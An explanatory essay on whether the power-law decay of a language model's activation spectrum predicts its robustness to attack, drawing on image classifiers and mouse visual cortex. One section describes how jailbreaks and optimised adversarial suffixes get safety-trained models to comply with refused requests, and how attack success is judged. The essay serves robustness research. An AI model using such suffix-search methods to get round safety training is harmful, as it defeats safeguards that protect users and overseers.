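# Does representational spectrum decay predict adversarial robustness in language models?

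## What an activation spectrum is, and what it means to attack a model

An activation spectrum summarizes how a neural network's internal responses vary from one input to the next. Across many inputs, these responses usually vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most. The spectrum lists the variance along each direction, from largest to smallest. In mouse visual cortex, the variance falls roughly as a power law, and according to a theorem from the same research, if it falls too slowly, small changes in input cause sharp changes in response. In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to image classifiers and asked whether the right spectrum protects them from deliberate attack. For language models, the question is whether the rate at which the spectrum decays predicts how easily an attacker can get a model past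 its safety training. No published study seems to have compared the two across a set of language models, so any answer must rely on indirect evidence, much of it from image classifiers and some from mice.

### From hidden states to a decay exponent

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a long vector of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, does further computation, and adds the result to the vector it started with. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. In the Llama and OLMo models that *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) examines, a hidden state has 4,096 entries. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last token's hidden state at the last layer.

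Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, built their spectra from exactly that vector. They ran 15,000 passages of web text through a model, up to 512 tokens each, and kept the last hidden state from every passage. That gives a table F with M = 15,000 rows and one column per dimension. Centring comes next: subtract from each column its own average. The covariance matrix is then

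Σ = FᵀF / M

and its entry in row i, column j measures how far dimensions i and j rise and fall together. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states (the principal components, for anyone who has met PCA), and each one's eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along it. Sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and the sorted list is the activation spectrum, also known as the eigenspectrum. The number of passages has to exceed the number of dimensions, since M centred points span at most M − 1 directions and every eigenvalue beyond that is zero whatever the model does.

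If the spectrum follows a power law, the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−α). Taking logarithms gives a straight line,

log λ_k = c − α log k

so fitting a line on log-log axes and flipping the sign of its slope gives α, the decay exponent. A larger α means a steeper spectrum, with the variance packed into fewer directions. A smaller α means a flatter one. At α = 0 every direction has the same variance, which is what whitening, a linear transformation that makes all variances equal, produces on purpose.

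The share of variance in the top directions depends strongly on α. With 4,096 dimensions and α = 1, the second direction has half the variance of the first, the third has a third, and so on. The total is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/4096 = 8.90 and the first ten terms sum to 2.93, so the top ten directions hold about 33% of the variance. With α = 0.5, the two sums are 126.5 and 5.02, and the share drops to 4%. With α = 1.5, they are 2.58 and 2.00, and the share rises to 77%.

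| Decay exponent α | Share of variance in the top direction | Share in the top ten | Directions needed for half the variance | Effective rank from eigenvalues | Effective rank from singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 4% | about 1,050 | about 3,140 | about 3,920 |
| 1 | 11% | 33% | 48 | about 430 | about 3,140 |
| 1.5 | 39% | 77% | 2 | about 21 | about 1,630 |

In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) did the same calculation for widths between 768 and 3,072 and got consistent results. At α = 1.5, the top direction holds about 39% at every width they tried. At α = 0.8, its share falls from 6.9% to 4.9% as the width grows. Extra dimensions take a substantial share only when the spectrum is flat.

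The last two columns need explaining. Effective rank is a count of the directions in real use. Divide each eigenvalue by the total to get shares p_k, compute the entropy of those shares, and take the exponential:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

The measure equals N when N directions share the variance equally and the rest have none. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) gave it its popular name, but computed the shares from the singular values of the activation table, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Li and colleagues use the eigenvalues and keep the name RankMe. Taking square roots makes the shares more even, so the two versions can give very different values for the same activations.

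The two versions of effective rank also differ widely on real models. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured both in a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 1,024 dimensions. One direction held 99.5% of the variance. The effective rank was 1.06 when computed from eigenvalues, as if the layer had a single usable direction, and 120 when computed from singular values. The eigenvalue version was so low because a handful of enormous activations, which are common in transformers, dominated the covariance, not because anything was wrong with the model. When Wang rescaled every token's vector to the same length, the eigenvalue version rose to 309.

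Real spectra are never clean power laws across all ranks, so estimating the decay exponent α requires choosing which ranks to fit a line to. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, fit from rank 10 to 90% of the dimensions and warn that the slope is sensitive to this choice. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, fit ranks 100 to 200 in their smallest language models and 400 to 800 in their largest. They also pool every token position, whereas Li and colleagues use only the last. Two values of α are comparable if the layer, the tokens and the fitting window match, but otherwise they may not be.

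Low-variance directions can still be important. Li and colleagues deleted the ten highest-variance directions from the final representations of Pythia-1B, and its accuracy on four-option science questions rose from 0.838 to 0.849. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 0.225, slightly worse than guessing.

### Two other spectra that go by similar names

Papers on neural networks discuss the spectra of at least three matrices: the activation covariance, the weight matrices and the Jacobian. It is easy to mistakenly apply a result about one to another. The question about attacks concerns the activation covariance, but the spectrum of the weights or the Jacobian could be a better predictor, or could explain any predictive power the activation spectrum has.

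A weight matrix W holds the learned parameters that a layer multiplies its input by. Its spectrum, the eigenvalues of WᵀW, can be computed without any inputs, so it is useful for judging models whose training data is secret. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. This work also uses an exponent called α, but for the density of eigenvalues: the number of eigenvalues near size u is proportional to u^(−α). A larger α therefore means that eigenvalues shrink more slowly with rank, the reverse of its meaning for activation spectra.

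Suppose the k-th largest eigenvalue is k^(−a). Then the number of eigenvalues above u is u^(−1/a), and differentiating gives a density proportional to u^(−(1 + 1/a)). The density exponent, α, is therefore 1 + 1/a. A decay by rank of 0.5 becomes 3, a decay of 1 becomes 2, and a decay of 1.5 becomes 1.67. The weight literature uses α, so a steeper spectrum has a smaller exponent there. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives the usual reading, in which a layer with α between 2 and 4 is well regularised, α below 2 suggests overfitting, and α above 4 suggests an undertrained layer. The well-regularised range corresponds to a decay by rank between 1 and 1/3, so α above 4 means a shallow spectrum, not a steep one.

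The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one input, and the singular values measure how much the network stretches a small nudge, from the most stretched direction to the least. The Jacobian can be computed for the whole network or for a single layer. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* uses the single-layer version, the derivative of one hidden state with respect to the previous one. The Jacobian measures local sensitivity at one input, whereas the covariance measures the spread of activations over a population of inputs, and spread alone doesn't determine sensitivity. For example, over a long interval sin(x) and sin(1000x) both have a variance of about one half, but the maximum slope of the second is a thousand times greater. Any connection between α and sensitivity must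 therefore come from the shape of the whole spectrum, together with assumptions about the inputs.

The covariance and Jacobian spectra can also differ in trained networks. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, tested 26 pretrained image encoders on a matching task that depends on where each shape is. Two standard summaries of the covariance spectrum correlated with accuracy at 0.10 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero, while the effective rank of the Jacobian correlated at 0.69. The task doesn't test resistance to attack, so this doesn't settle anything about robustness, but it does rule out treating one spectrum as a substitute for the other.

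### Attacking a classifier and attacking a chatbot

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model errs. For images "slightly" has an exact meaning, a norm bound. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that raises the model's error as much as possible while no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε:

maximise Loss(f(s + δ), y) subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i

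where s is the image, f the network and y the correct label. Nassar and colleagues use two standard versions. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps (40 in their case) and returns to the allowed range whenever it strays outside. Robustness is then the accuracy that survives at a given ε. It's easy to see why smoothness should matter: if the response barely moves when the input barely moves, an attacker with a budget of ε has little to work with.

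Attacks on text differ from attacks on images in two ways. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that tokens, unlike pixels, don't vary continuously, which makes gradient-based search harder. The attacker's goal also differs. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, formalises this as transforming a harmful request into another prompt and checking whether the response fulfils the original intent. The definition has no ε to limit the size of the change, so the new prompt can be a role-play, a translation or a conversation over many turns, and it may share almost no words with the original request. An argument about small input changes doesn't obviously apply to attacks like these.

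The closest thing in text to an adversarial image is the adversarial suffix, a string that an optimisation procedure finds and the attacker appends to a request. The procedure generally tries candidate strings and keeps those that make compliance more likely, using signals such as the model's gradients or output probabilities. An attacker with full access to the model's internals (a white-box attack) can use the gradients directly, while one who sees only inputs and outputs (a black-box attack) may have to search against a substitute model. The change is small in a loose sense because the original request stays in place, but a couple of dozen odd tokens are much easier to notice than slight changes to an image's pixels.

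The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted output. A judge, usually another language model but sometimes a person, decides whether each attempt succeeded by comparing the response with the original request, since the rewritten prompt may disguise what the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys relied on this number alone. The rate doesn't measure usefulness, so a system that gives vague, safe-looking answers to everything scores as highly robust. The rate also depends on more than the model and the attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) held both fixed, changed only the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and found that ordinary, harmless wording substantially changed the success rate. Any test of whether α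 predicts "jailbreakability" therefore has to specify the attack, the judge and the system prompt.

### What "predict" could mean

The most ambitious reading of the question is that α can rank different models by robustness. One test would be to measure α for twenty chatbots, attack them all, and check whether the two rankings match. A match would be useful because measuring α requires only ordinary text and no attack. But confounding is worst in this kind of comparison, since models differ in width, architecture, training data and amount of safety training, and any of these could change α and the attack success rate separately. Research on accuracy also gives reason for caution. Garrido and colleagues advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method. Arputharaj and colleagues tested spectral and other label-free measures on 260 vision models and found that the reliability of every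 measure depended on the architecture and the training objective.

Following one model through training, or comparing sibling runs, removes much of that. Using this approach, Liu and colleagues found that within a model family, α early in training ranked the runs by how much text they would need to reach a target loss, with a mean rank correlation of 0.97. They were predicting training efficiency and did not attack the models. Wang's experiments show that even in this cleaner setting, damage can change the spectrum in different directions depending on its kind. Fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B repeatedly on the same eight examples left its loss on held-out text 75% worse than a healthy run's, yet the effective rank from eigenvalues nearly doubled, from 175 to 329. Too high a learning rate also damaged the model, but in that case RankMe on centred activations fell.

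Flagging a single prompt as an attack is a separate task, and hidden states seem to work well for it. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) covers nine types of jailbreak on small language models and reports that hidden states at every layer carry enough information to tell the types of prompt apart. Such a detector uses the position of a hidden state, whereas α describes the spread of thousands of them. One hidden state is a single point, so it has no spectrum. Even pooling all the tokens of a 50-token prompt gives at most 49 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096, too few for the windows that Liu and colleagues use. Even a detector that caught every jailbreak would not show whether models with steeper spectra are harder to jailbreak.

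## Why a slowly decaying spectrum makes a response less smooth

A covariance matrix contains no derivatives, but its spectrum can still constrain how sharply a response changes, because there are few independent patterns that vary slowly with the input. A response with variance in only a few independent directions can vary slowly in all of them, but one with variance in thousands of directions has to include patterns that rise and fall quickly as the input changes, and those have steep slopes. Unless the variance in the later directions is small enough, these steep slopes dominate the response's overall slope.

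Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, made this precise while trying to explain their recordings from mice. Suppose the inputs lie on a manifold of dimension d (a surface, possibly curved, on which d numbers specify a position), and a function f maps each input to the activity of N neurons. As Nassar and colleagues restate the theorem, f can be continuous and differentiable in the limit of infinitely many neurons only if the n-th eigenvalue falls faster than n^(−α_c), where

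α_c = 1 + 2/d

The dimension d is the number of ways the inputs vary, which can be far smaller than the number of pixels. The threshold is 3 when d = 1, 2 when d = 2, 1.2 when d = 10 and 1.02 when d = 100. Natural images vary in very many ways, so their threshold is close to 1, and the slowest spectral decay a smooth response can have is close to 1/n.

### A stimulus on a circle

The case d = 1 is easy to work out by hand. Let the stimulus be an angle θ that returns to its starting point after a full turn. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2024), in *Energy-information trade-off makes the cortical critical power law the optimal coding*, use a population whose responses come in pairs:

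n^(−α/2) cos nθ and n^(−α/2) sin nθ, for n = 1, 2, …, N

Here n is a frequency, the number of times the response rises and falls as θ goes once round the circle. Sines and cosines of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the circle, so these coordinates are already the principal directions. Each pair has a total variance of λₙ = n^(−α). Real neurons would mix the coordinates, but rotating the axes changes neither the spectrum nor any distance between responses. (Each frequency takes up two ranks, so the rank is about 2n. A constant factor doesn't change the exponent.)

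Differentiating cos nθ or sin nθ brings down a factor of n, which becomes n² after squaring. Since sin² + cos² = 1, the angle drops out, and the squared slope of the whole response is

Σ n² λₙ = Σ n^(2−α)

at every θ. Whether this sum settles down as the population grows depends only on α.

| Frequencies included | Squared slope, α = 2 | Squared slope, α = 3 | Squared slope, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
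| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.79 | 1.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 14.39 | 1.64 |

At α = 2 every frequency adds 1, so the slope grows without limit. At α = 4 the terms are 1/n² and the sum converges to π²/6. The boundary is α = 3, which is the theorem's 1 + 2/1. There the terms are 1/n and the sum still diverges, but only logarithmically.

With α = 2 and infinitely many frequencies, the response is continuous even though its slope is infinite. Moving the stimulus by a small angle h moves the response by about √(πh). This distance shrinks to zero as h does, but its ratio to h grows without limit. A step of 0.01 radians moves the response by 0.177, and a step a hundred times smaller moves it by 0.0177, only ten times less. With α = 4, the same two steps move the response by 0.0128 and 0.000128, in proportion to the step.

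*The Dynamics of Neural Codes in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Barrios Morales, 2024) reports that a response whose spectrum decays with exponent α between 1 and 1 + 2/d can be continuous but not differentiable, and that below 1 it can't be continuous either. On the circle, the total variance Σ n^(−α) becomes infinite at α = 1. If we rescale the response to keep the total fixed, nearly all the variance moves to ever higher frequencies as the population grows. The responses to any two different angles, however close, then become almost uncorrelated.

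### From one dimension to many

The general threshold follows from counting waves by frequency. On a d-dimensional input, a wave has one whole-number frequency for each coordinate, so it corresponds to a point on a d-dimensional grid, and its overall frequency is that point's distance from the origin. The number of grid points within a distance r grows as r^d, like the volume of a ball. If the waves are ranked from slowest to fastest, the n-th therefore has a frequency proportional to n^(1/d).

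There are many more slow patterns in high dimensions. Doubling the highest allowed frequency doubles the number of patterns when d = 1 and multiplies it by about a thousand when d = 10. A response to a high-dimensional input can therefore spread its variance over many directions before it has to use fast patterns.

The rest is the same calculation as before. The n-th direction has a variance of n^(−α) and a squared frequency proportional to n^(2/d), so the squared slope is proportional to

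Σ n^(2/d − α)

This is finite only if α − 2/d > 1, or equivalently α > 1 + 2/d. The argument also holds when the inputs don't form a neat grid of angles, because the natural vibration patterns of other smooth d-dimensional shapes have frequencies that grow with rank at the same rate.

### What a flatter spectrum buys

A very steep spectrum is best for smoothness, but it makes a network's responses to different inputs hard to tell apart. According to Stringer and colleagues, a population is most efficient when its responses are high-dimensional and uncorrelated, and most robust when they are lower-dimensional and correlated.

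A linear readout, which takes a weighted sum of the activity and applies a cutoff, can sort stimuli in more ways when the responses span more dimensions. Four stimuli can be sorted into two groups in 16 ways. The readout can produce 8 of these groupings if the four responses lie along a line, 14 if they lie in a plane with no three on the same line, and all 16 if they lie in three dimensions and not all in one plane. In general, according to *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, the number of classifications a linear readout can produce grows exponentially with dimensionality. The extra dimensions have to come from nonlinear responses. *Neural population coding* illustrates this with two neurons whose responses mix the same stimulus features linearly, so that all their joint responses fall on a line. A nonlinear mixture spreads the responses out and reduces the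 computation the readout has to do.

Noise links this to α, because without it a readout could amplify any direction with nonzero variance. Suppose the noise in each direction has a thousandth of the top direction's signal variance. The signal is then at least as strong as the noise in 1,000 directions if α = 1, 31 if α = 2, and 10 if α = 3.

Whether the extra directions are worth having depends on the task. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* discusses tasks in which the inputs form random, well-separated clusters. In these tasks, less overlap between the responses to different clusters means better generalization. Bordelon and Pehlevan, in *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, found that a non-differentiable code can generalize better than a differentiable one if it suits the task and training examples are few.

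Stringer and colleagues conjectured that a spectrum near the threshold gets the best of both, as flat as it can be while the response stays smooth. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, dispute the part about robustness. They asked how precisely the best possible decoder could recover the stimulus from noisy activity, and measured this by the Fisher information, whose inverse is a lower bound on the variance of an unbiased decoder's error. For the circle it is

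I = S / (σ₀² + σ₁² S)

where S is the squared slope, σ₀ is the noise in each neuron and σ₁ is the noise in the stimulus itself. A larger slope makes the neural noise less harmful, because the same change of stimulus moves the activity further. Once S is infinite, only the stimulus noise matters and I equals 1/σ₁². With both noise levels at 0.01, the information is 10,000 for every α up to 3, then drops to about 6,200 at α = 4 and 5,200 at α = 6. The non-differentiable codes come out on top.

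They do so because flattening the spectrum adds fast patterns without removing the slow ones, and a decoder can rely mainly on the slow ones. When Tatsukawa and Teramae removed neurons from a simulated population, starting with those tuned to the highest frequencies, the precision of the estimate hardly changed until few neurons were left. When they started with the lowest frequencies, precision fell much more and much sooner. In their account, the brain stays near the threshold because a flatter spectrum uses more energy without adding information.

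This is a good objection to the idea that a non-smooth representation is inherently unreliable, but it doesn't apply directly to attacks. The noise in these calculations is small and random, and the decoder is the best one possible. A trained network uses the readout it learned, which may not be the best one, and an attacker can search for the perturbation that causes the largest error in that readout's output.

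### A floor for the slope, with no ceiling

The circle example gave the largest variances to the slowest patterns. The definition of a spectrum doesn't require this arrangement, but it is the smoothest one, because swapping two patterns would put more variance on the faster of the two. The theorem therefore covers every possible response, since if the smoothest arrangement of a spectrum has an infinite slope, so does every other. A steep spectrum doesn't guarantee a smooth response, because the variance may be on fast patterns.

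The condition α > 1 + 2/d is necessary but not sufficient for the response to be differentiable. For example, suppose the n-th pair on the circle has a variance of 2^(−n) and a frequency of 2^n. The variance eventually decays faster than any power law, but each pair contributes 4^n × 2^(−n) = 2^n to the squared slope, so the sum is infinite and the response isn't differentiable anywhere.

Papers don't always make clear that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. Barrios Morales calls it necessary, but *Unveiling the intrinsic dynamics of biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) words it as if the right exponent were also enough to make the representation smooth. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) makes a similar claim about the kernel, a function that measures how similar the responses to two inputs are. It credits Stringer and colleagues with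 the result that the kernel is continuous if and only if α > 1. The "if" half needs further assumptions. For example, a single neuron whose response jumps from 0 to 1 at some angle is discontinuous, even though its spectrum has only one nonzero eigenvalue and so is as steep as possible. In the older mathematics of kernels, *Approximation of Eigenfunctions in Kernel-based Spaces* (2014) states that a smooth kernel guarantees fast decay, and treats whether fast decay implies smoothness as a separate question.

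If the theorem applied to networks of ordinary size, a flat enough spectrum would at least prove that a response is rough, because smoothness requires the spectrum to decay fast enough.

### Finite width

This argument applies only in the limit of infinite width. A finite network with differentiable components is differentiable whatever its α, because a sum of finitely many terms cannot diverge. Nassar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but point to evidence that sufficiently wide networks behave much like infinitely wide ones. The type of unit also matters in that limit. *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that random networks of step functions belong to a fractal class, while random networks of ReLUs, the standard units that output zero for negative inputs, belong to a regular one. Training can change the geometry in either case.

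We can calculate how much the spectrum constrains a layer with 4,096 directions by fixing the total variance, giving the n-th direction a frequency of exactly n^(1/d), and comparing the root-mean-square slope with that of a response that uses only the slowest pattern. This assignment of frequencies is the smoothest possible, so each number below is a minimum for its α.

| Decay exponent α | Minimum relative slope, d = 1 | Minimum relative slope, d = 10 |
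|---|---|---|
| 0 (whitened) | 2,365 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 971 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 50 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.02 |

The spectrum matters a great deal for a one-dimensional input but barely matters for a ten-dimensional one, because 4,096 directions aren't enough to use up the slow patterns. With ten dimensions, even a completely flat spectrum allows a slope as low as about twice the smallest possible. The minimum slope also falls steadily through the threshold, which is 1.2 for d = 10. It is 1.57 at α = 1, 1.38 at α = 1.2 and 1.24 at α = 1.4.

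This weakens the theoretical case considerably. Photographs and passages of text surely vary in more than ten ways, which lowers the minimum further. If one network of this width is a hundred times more sensitive than another, the theorem can't explain the difference. α might still predict sensitivity in practice, since training could change both together, but that would be an empirical pattern needing its own evidence.

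### The average slope and the worst case

The sums above describe an average. On the circle, the average and the worst case are the same, because the slope is the same at every angle and there is only one line along which to move. When the input has many dimensions and the response is uneven, the average can be far smaller than the steepest slope an attacker can find.

The average over directions can hide high sensitivity in a few of them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Suppose the response depends on only one direction. A random nudge then typically has 1/388 (one over the square root of 150,528) of the effect of an equally long nudge along that direction. A network could therefore pass any reasonable test with random noise and still fail against an attacker who follows the gradient.

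Averaging over inputs hides more. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, summarize a network's sensitivity with the matrix JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian at an input x. A small step of length ε in the direction v changes the response by a squared distance of about

ε² vᵀ JᵀJ v

They average this matrix over a dataset and look for the directions in which the average is largest, or in which two groups of networks differ most. As they note, a direction shared by the whole dataset can't do better, on average, than directions chosen separately for each image:

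max over v of the average ≤ average of the max over v

The difference can be large. Suppose each of 1,000 images has its own sensitive direction, all perpendicular to one another, and each image's squared slope is 100 along its own direction and zero along any direction perpendicular to it. Then no shared direction has an average squared slope above 0.1, but an attacker who picks a direction for each image gets a squared slope of 100 on every image.

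A derivative also describes only infinitely small steps, whereas an attacker's step has a definite size. *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026) argues that any single smoothness score has this kind of limitation, and that the measurement should match the perturbation's scale, direction and point of entry into the network. On the circle, a step of 0.1 radians moves the response by 0.56 when α = 2 and by 0.13 when α = 4. These changes differ by a factor of about four, even though the slope is infinite at α = 2 and finite at α = 4.

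The spectrum also misses directions in which the data never vary. Suppose every input in a dataset has two coordinates, x and y, with y always zero, and the response is x + 1000y. On this dataset the response equals x, so its variance and spectrum are the same as they would be without the second term. But an attacker who can change y can exploit a slope of 1,000. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) cites a more general theorem by Anders and colleagues (2020), which shows that a function can be zero everywhere on the data manifold and still have almost any gradient pointing away from it. The same work cautions that gradients off the manifold aren't arbitrary in trained networks, since limited capacity and the training procedure constrain them. But a spectrum computed from ordinary inputs doesn't measure those gradients, and an attacker who can change every pixel independently has no reason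 to stay on the manifold. For language models, even a small step has to be defined differently, because tokens are discrete.

### A steep spectrum with a fragile decision

The theorem is also silent about what happens after the layer in question. A classifier or a chatbot turns its activations into an output, and the output may depend heavily on a direction that has almost no variance. Two coordinates on the circle are enough to show what can go wrong:

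r₁ = cos θ

r₂ = 0.01 sin 1000θ

The first is large and smooth, while the second is tiny and switches between its highest and lowest values every 0.18 degrees. They are uncorrelated, with variances of 0.5 and 0.00005, so the first direction accounts for 99.99% of the variance. Two eigenvalues are too few to establish a power law, but the exponent that fits them is 13.3, far above any threshold in the theorem.

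If the output is "yes" when r₂ is positive and "no" otherwise, every stimulus is within 0.0016 radians (0.09 degrees) of one with the opposite answer. An attacker who can shift the angle by 0.01 radians can therefore flip every decision. If the output instead depends on the sign of r₁, with the activations unchanged, the answer changes at only two points on the circle, and the same attacker can flip only 0.6% of decisions. The spectrum is identical in both cases, but robustness to this attacker rises from zero to 99.4%.

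The Jacobian would have shown that the second coordinate is more sensitive to small input changes, since it contributes 50 to the mean squared slope and the first contributes 0.5. The covariance ranks the coordinates in the opposite order because it omits the factor of frequency squared.

A decision can also be robust when the spectrum is flat. Suppose we add a thousand fast coordinates to r₁, each with the same variance as r₁, but the output doesn't depend on them. The spectrum is now flat and the average slope is very large, but the decision is as robust as before. The decoder in Tatsukawa and Teramae's calculation similarly relies on the slow patterns.

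Both examples are artificial, and a real network's readout might rely on high-variance directions heavily enough to make the examples irrelevant. Pythia-1B doesn't seem to work that way, since it did no worse in Li and colleagues' test when they removed its ten highest-variance directions.

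## What has been measured in visual cortex

The theorem came from an experiment on mice. Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, while the mice looked at about 2,800 natural images. The variance fell off with an exponent close to 1, which is almost the slowest decay the theorem allows for inputs as varied as photographs. They concluded that V1 is as efficient as it can be while staying smooth.

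Each photograph appeared for half a second, and the whole set was shown twice. The mice could run on a floating ball while a microscope tracked calcium in their neurons, and software estimated firing rates from the calcium signal. Across seven recordings, lines fitted to ranks 11 to 500 gave an average exponent of 1.01.

Natural images also have a power-law spectrum, so the exponent might have come from the photographs rather than the brain. Stringer and colleagues therefore whitened the images, and the exponent stayed near 1. They also showed the mice stimuli that vary in fewer ways, for which the theorem requires a faster decay, and the exponents were larger. These larger exponents are better evidence for the theory than the value near 1, because many mechanisms could produce one particular exponent but fewer would make it rise as the stimuli lose dimensions.

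### Separating the signal from the noise

A neuron's response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next. Barrios Morales cites an estimate that about half of the variance in visual cortex activity is unrelated to encoding the stimulus. Ordinary PCA can't separate this noise from the response to the images, so it gives the spectrum of the two combined.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose 1,000 neurons have a stimulus-driven spectrum of exactly 1/n, and each neuron also has independent noise with a variance of 0.0075, so noise makes up half of the total variance. Even with unlimited images, ordinary PCA would give an n-th eigenvalue of 1/n + 0.0075. Between ranks 11 and 500, the spectrum would decay with an average log-log slope of 0.61 instead of 1, and a response at the edge of smoothness would look much rougher than it is. Noise confined to a few directions can instead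 make the spectrum look too steep.

Cross-validated PCA (cvPCA), which Stringer and colleagues developed for this experiment, relies on the noise being different each time an image appears. It finds the principal directions from the first showing of the images, then projects the responses from both showings onto each direction. For each image it multiplies the two projections together, and it averages the products over all images. If s is the stimulus-driven part of a projection and e₁ and e₂ are the noise on the two showings, the product is

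(s + e₁)(s + e₂) = s² + s e₁ + s e₂ + e₁e₂

The last three terms average to zero because the noise is as often positive as negative and is independent between showings. This leaves the average of s², the stimulus-driven variance. Ordinary PCA in effect squares a single projection, so its average, that of (s + e₁)², also includes the variance of the noise. Artificial networks don't need this correction if they give the same response to an input every time.

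### A break in the power law

cvPCA removes noise from the variances but not from the directions. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, point out that the directions it uses are those of signal and noise together. Suppose the signal has a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along another, and there is strong noise along the diagonal between them. The top direction is then close to the diagonal. The signal's variance is 2.5 along the diagonal and also 2.5 perpendicular to it, so cvPCA would give a flat spectrum of about 2.5 and 2.5 where the truth is 4 and 1. Measuring along the wrong axes can only even out the variances.

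Pospisil and Pillow tested how much this matters by simulating data that resembled the seven mouse recordings but had a known exponent. cvPCA underestimated the exponent even when signal and noise had the same principal directions, and underestimated it more when the directions were unrelated. The number of images also limits the analysis, since 2,800 images can reveal at most 2,800 of the 10,000 eigenvalues.

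Their own estimator, MEME (short for "minimize eigenmoment error"), avoids estimating directions at all. It uses the moments of the spectrum, which are averages of powers of the N eigenvalues:

m_p = (λ₁^p + λ₂^p + … + λ_N^p) / N

MEME estimates the eigenvalues of the signal covariance from their moments, where the p-th moment is the sum of their p-th powers. Each image is shown twice, and multiplying every neuron's response on the first showing by every neuron's response on the second gives a very poor but unbiased estimate of the covariance matrix. The product of p such matrices from p different images has a diagonal that sums, on average, to the p-th moment. MEME averages this sum over many sets of images, then searches a family of spectra chosen in advance, such as power laws, for the one whose moments match best. In the simulations where cvPCA was biased, MEME recovered the exponent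 accurately.

No single power law fitted the real recordings. In one example, the best-fitting power law had an exponent of 0.90, but its moments fell outside the confidence intervals of the measured moments. Pospisil and Pillow then tried a broken power law, which allows the exponent to change once, and it fitted better in all seven recordings. The exponent was about 0.5 over the first ten directions and averaged 1.20 after that. Stringer and colleagues had fitted their line to ranks in the steeper part, so the bias of cvPCA could explain why they got 1.01.

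The bend changes how the variance is distributed, although the top ten directions together still hold about 30% of it, as they would under a 1/n law over 10,000 directions. The first direction holds about 6% under the broken power law, compared with 10% under the 1/n law. The steeper tail has a larger effect, since reaching 75% of the variance takes 357 directions on average, compared with 902 under the 1/n law.

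This makes V1 either higher- or lower-dimensional than Stringer and colleagues thought, depending on the measure. The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², is another count of the directions in use and depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues. It was 1.68 times higher than a 1/n law would give, so the 2024 preprint described the dimensionality as much higher than previously thought. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), keeps the broken power law but describes the representation as "substantially lower-dimensional".

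The theorem is about the tail of the spectrum, where the new estimate is steeper. An exponent of 1.2 is above the threshold of 1 + 2/d whenever d, the number of dimensions along which the images vary, is greater than ten. V1 therefore still meets the necessary condition for smoothness, by a wider margin than before. But the reanalysis undermines the claim that V1's spectrum is as flat as smoothness permits. That claim had been the theory's most striking success, because it seemed to predict a specific exponent. Without it, the theory gives only a lower bound on the exponent, which many spectra would satisfy.

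Pospisil and Pillow suggest that efficiency might explain the spectrum's shape without requiring smoothness. They cite Atick and Redlich, who found that the most efficient linear code whitens its input when the input has little noise, but has a steep spectrum when the input is noisy. Pospisil and Pillow don't show that realistic noise would produce a bend at the tenth direction.

Davidovich and Roudi had already questioned the exponent for natural images in *Bayesian interpolation for power laws in neural data analysis* (2022). They found that it varied with the assumed model, the range of ranks and the recording. The conclusion that responses are smooth still held for low-dimensional stimuli but became doubtful for natural images, where the original estimate was so close to the threshold that a small error could put it on either side. Pospisil and Pillow's steeper tail would put natural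 images on the smooth side as well.

Stringer and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. The peer review file of *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* (2026), a paper from Stringer's group on spontaneous brain activity, discusses bias in another of their estimators, SVCA, which consistently overestimated the exponent in simulations. This doesn't answer the criticism, because SVCA is not the method behind the 1/n result and its error is in the opposite direction.

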